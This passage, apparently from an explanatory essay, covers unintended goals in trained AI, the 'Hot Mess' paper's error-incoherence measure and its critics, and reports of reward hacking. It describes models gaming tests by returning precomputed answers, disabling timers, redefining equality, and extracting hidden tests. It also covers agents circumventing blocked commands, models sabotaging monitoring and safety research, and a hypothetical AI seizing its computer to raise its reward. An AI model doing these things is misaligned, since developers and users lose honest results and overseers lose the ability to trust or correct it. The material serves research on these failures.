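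These verdicts all depend on which changes have been tried. The frozen CoinRun network pursues the right-hand end of the level across many arrangements of obstacles, but it would presumably keep pressing the same buttons if an experimenter swapped the controls for left and right. It would therefore fail the stricter test by Kenton and colleagues, which requires a system to adapt when its actions have different effects.

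### Does reward become the goal?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a machine trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward, because reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. Turing's 1950 description of a reward signal supports this view. In that description, a reward makes the machine more likely to repeat the events that led up to it. Turing remarked that this does not presuppose any feelings on the machine's part, and it does not require the machine to represent reward either.

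CoinRun supports Turner too. Only the coin had ever earned reward, yet the agent ran past it. If the agent had been pursuing reward but was mistaken about where to find it, it should have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate of future reward was highest. Instead, the actor went through the wall every time.

We should be careful about saying that the boat wanted points, because points strengthened whatever the agent had been doing when it earned them. This might have produced a tendency to chase targets or to circle in that particular lagoon, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

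Turner's objection applies less well to programs that use their objective to choose actions. Samuel's checkers player calculates the piece count every time it chooses a move, so its search does aim at its stated objective. A trained system might also come to represent its own reward and act to increase it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its reward signal to a high value. The objection means we can't assume training will produce such a system, but it doesn't rule one out.

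The objection doesn't count against the idea of an unintended goal either, because the two conditions concern only where the system's behaviour leads when circumstances change, not reward. If anything, Turner's point gives designers more reason to worry. If reward always became the goal, they could identify a system's goal by reading its reward function. Because it doesn't, they still have to find out what the system has learned to pursue, even if the reward function is perfect.

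### Rational for the goal, wrong for the designer

Decision theory does not require an agent to have sensible ends, so a machine's behaviour can be rational for the goal it pursues and still be contrary to what its designers want. If the goal was to score points, the boat was right to stay in the lagoon rather than finish the race. If an agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end of a level, a detour to collect a coin would waste time. In Doyle's terms, these choices are at least implicitly rational, whether or not the machine compared any alternatives.

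This claim is more substantial than the one that follows from Shah's construction, which fits any behaviour. If the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end, we can predict what it will do in a level it has never seen, and that prediction could be wrong.

Lovelace's remark offers little reassurance in such cases, because although people wrote every line of the code that led the boat to drive in circles, nobody ordered it to do so. Making the machine more rational wouldn't help while its goal stayed the same, since a more efficient program in Wiener's bottle factory would have bankrupted the owner sooner.

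## Whether unintended behaviour is systematic or erratic

A machine with an unintended goal should keep going wrong in the same way, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. If a machine goes wrong differently every time, it makes little sense to say that it is pursuing a goal. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls the narrow pursuit of a wrong goal supercoherence, and behaviour without a consistent goal incoherence. He points out that people are intelligent but often a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour, and suggests that advanced AI may be too.

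Sohl-Dickstein's first evidence was a small survey. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. The survey recorded only opinions, but *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), with Sohl-Dickstein as senior author, later measured the errors of language models directly.

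### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One machine always answers 3, and another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Every answer is wrong by 3, so both machines have a mean squared error of 9, but only one of them always makes the same mistake. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error like this:

- Squared bias = (average answer − right answer)²
- Variance = the average of (answer − average answer)²
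- Mean squared error = squared bias + variance

Bias and variance add up to the total error because a machine's deviations from its own average cancel out. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
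|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 or 5, equally often | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |

The paper's first version called this measure simply "incoherence", but the measure is unrelated to the axioms of decision theory. A model could give the same wrong answer every time and still have circular preferences.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead asked a single trained model the same question repeatedly. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities. For programming tasks, they scored the model's code 1 for each software test it passed and 0 for each it failed, with 1 as the target.

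Under this scoring, if the code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. A model that fails a test one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, whatever causes the failures.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. The models answered difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. They also attempted 500 programming problems from SWE-bench and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each item.

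On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned more or took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to a question about disconnection in almost every sample.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors. To check, the researchers split each model's answers to each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more erratic. The researchers found the same when they split programming attempts by number of actions.

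This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but longer reasoning may still not be the cause. Perhaps a short argument can make only one wrong answer look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then end in a wider range of wrong answers because of the question, not because reasoning makes a model erratic.

Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With o4-mini, the researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. By the same rule, averaging 32 answers from the machine that outputs 3 or −3 would cut its variance from 9 to about 0.28, but averaging would not reduce the error of the machine that always outputs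 3. An agent that acts in the world can seldom use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a customer's files cannot be repeated and averaged.

### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU. Their remaining errors were more systematic on the easy questions but somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

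Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser by predicting its steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective before they could pursue it reliably.

That result is weak evidence about unintended goals, because every training example led to the same lowest point and the networks, unlike the CoinRun agent, had no rival goal to learn.

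In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding, and acknowledge that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent.

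### Does low bias rule out a goal?

In the best-known criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a tendency to pursue something else. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time without having a goal of misleading chemists. The smallest imitation optimisers were biased because they could not follow the correct path for long. A fall in bias therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has lost a goal.

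Sohl-Dickstein replied that he did not understand the distinction, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency. He also trusts measured trends in the components of error more than thought experiments about superintelligent machines. He is right that we need things we can measure, but a lack of ability and a different goal would lead to different behaviour. A model that lacks a fact should improve when given it, whereas a model with another goal may use the fact to pursue that goal.

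Variance does not rule out a goal either. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, varies their moves unpredictably in order to win.

RobertM also objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, its errors are almost entirely variance, but it is extremely accurate. RobertM asks why a high proportion of variance should reassure anyone who fears that such a model will pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that any unintended goal would then be unlikely to stay the same over time or across copies of the model, unless training had directly rewarded that goal.

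A more serious problem is a model that behaves well during tests in order to pursue other aims later. Sohl-Dickstein classifies this as bias, because the model would consistently cause an outcome that nobody wanted. RobertM replies that such a model would still look friendly and erratic during testing. RobertM is right, since the formula can only divide up errors that the test brings out.

One commenter made a good case for the paper's relevance. A machine with a powerful general ability to plan and a fixed wrong goal would usually have no reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence that today's models are not such machines. But the evidence is weak, because a multiple-choice science question gives a model little opportunity to pursue anything except the right answer.

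On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so making the test harder would lower error-incoherence. The main finding is therefore less obvious than another commenter thought, on the grounds that harder tasks naturally lead to more random mistakes.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis, since larger models were no less coherent in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and erratic errors. However, those two settings were the survey and the imitation optimisers, and the results for language models were mixed.

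After the criticism, one of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and the revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post but stood by the paper.

The paper's conclusions also leave out an important kind of failure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far the model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second part was small in their tasks but worry that it could dominate as models improve, so they recommend more research on reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming by language models.

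### Cheating on tests in 2025

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported many cases of such cheating by OpenAI's model o3. In one, described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any answer would match the correct one.

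These tricks differ, but they all raise the score without doing the work. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The boat in CoastRunners had no information about what people wanted, so ignorance explains its behaviour much better than it explains o3's. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended.

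METR also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating. It added various sentences to one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| Addition to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
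| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Each row covers only 20 runs, so the differences between rows could easily be due to chance. But none of the additions came close to stopping the cheating, which makes it hard to blame the cheating on unclear instructions. METR concedes that o3 may have recognised the story about Alzheimer's research as artificial.

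METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could usually see the whole scoring program. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

These rates show that we can infer little about goals from error-incoherence. If we score an honest attempt as 1 and a cheating one as 0, error-incoherence in the Alzheimer's version would be 0.3, because 30% of the attempts were honest, and most of the error would be bias. If o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts at every task, error-incoherence would be 0.993. The cheating would then count as almost entirely noise, even if every instance was a deliberate attempt to raise the score.

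### Cheating on tests in 2026

In June 2026 METR found that cheating could change its estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by a factor of more than twenty. Time horizon, a measure of a model's ability, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

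METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same software, although it thinks the wording of the tasks can affect such rates. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

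The table also shows why bias must be measured against a target. A successful cheat counts as an error if the target is to solve the problem as the user asked, but not if the target is to pass the tests. A benchmark that records only passed tests can therefore show low bias for a model that cheats regularly. Rogero describes an audit by the software company Cursor in which another AI model reviewed Claude Opus 4.8's work on a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved a known answer instead of working one out.

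Rogero wrote his review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but he reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Two comparisons found that they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third found the opposite. Another study found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder ones.

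Cheating may also affect behaviour unrelated to test scores. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack during training. According to Rogero's summary, the models became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

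A narrow habit of exploiting tests would not explain the sabotage, so the models seem to have learned something more general, though not necessarily a single goal. In the same study, researchers reduced the problem by telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. If models simply learned to pursue reward, this permission should have made little difference. Nobody fully understands why the method works, but its success suggests that what a model learns from cheating depends on whether the cheating breaks its instructions.

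In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

### A goal, a habit or noise?

A single failure can come from a stable unintended goal, a learned habit or noise. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and see what the machine does.

| Change | Unintended goal | Learned habit | Noise |
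|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same task again | The same result, perhaps by other means | The same action | Unrelated errors |
| Block the usual method | Another method with the same result | The old action again, or none | No particular response |
| Remove the benefit of the action, and tell the machine | The action stops | The action continues | No particular response |
| Give it an unfamiliar kind of task | The same result where it is possible | The action only if the task resembles training | Unrelated errors |

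In 2026, some versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Training on those answers then strengthened the tendency. The mistake was systematic, so it would count as bias, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that the models mentioned the creatures in order to achieve a goal.

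Some of the cheating may be a habit too. METR gave o3 a programming task with no answers included, and in many runs o3 wrote code to read the answers anyway. METR suspects that o3 learned to do this in training. But o3 seems to have assumed that the answers were there, so a system aiming for a high score might have done the same. A better test would be to tell the model truthfully that no answers exist and see whether it still looks for them.

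Agents' responses to blocked methods are stronger evidence of a goal. When Qwen's developers blocked certain commands their agents used to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get there. Rogero reports that agents often escalate this way when one route to the answers is closed. Noise would not explain this, and a fixed habit would explain it only if training had also taught the workarounds.

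Even so, an agent can pursue a high score within one task without having a stable goal across tasks. METR's tasks usually ask for a high score, so the goal may come from the prompt, and the model may just be too careless about how it achieves it. Telling the model not to cheat didn't help, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

A July 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed this more directly. The researchers trained versions of o3 on different claims about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program would reward, then tested them where the user's preferences conflicted with the grader's criteria. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader's criteria, and increasingly so as training progressed. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, the test separates two aims that usually lead to the same behaviour.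 It is the best evidence here that training can produce a general tendency to meet graders' criteria, although it concerns a single model.

METR warns that if developers penalise the cheating their monitors detect, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitors miss. It would therefore become more worried if future models suddenly showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. To find out whether a model had stopped cheating, researchers would need to check its work with a method that was not used in its training.
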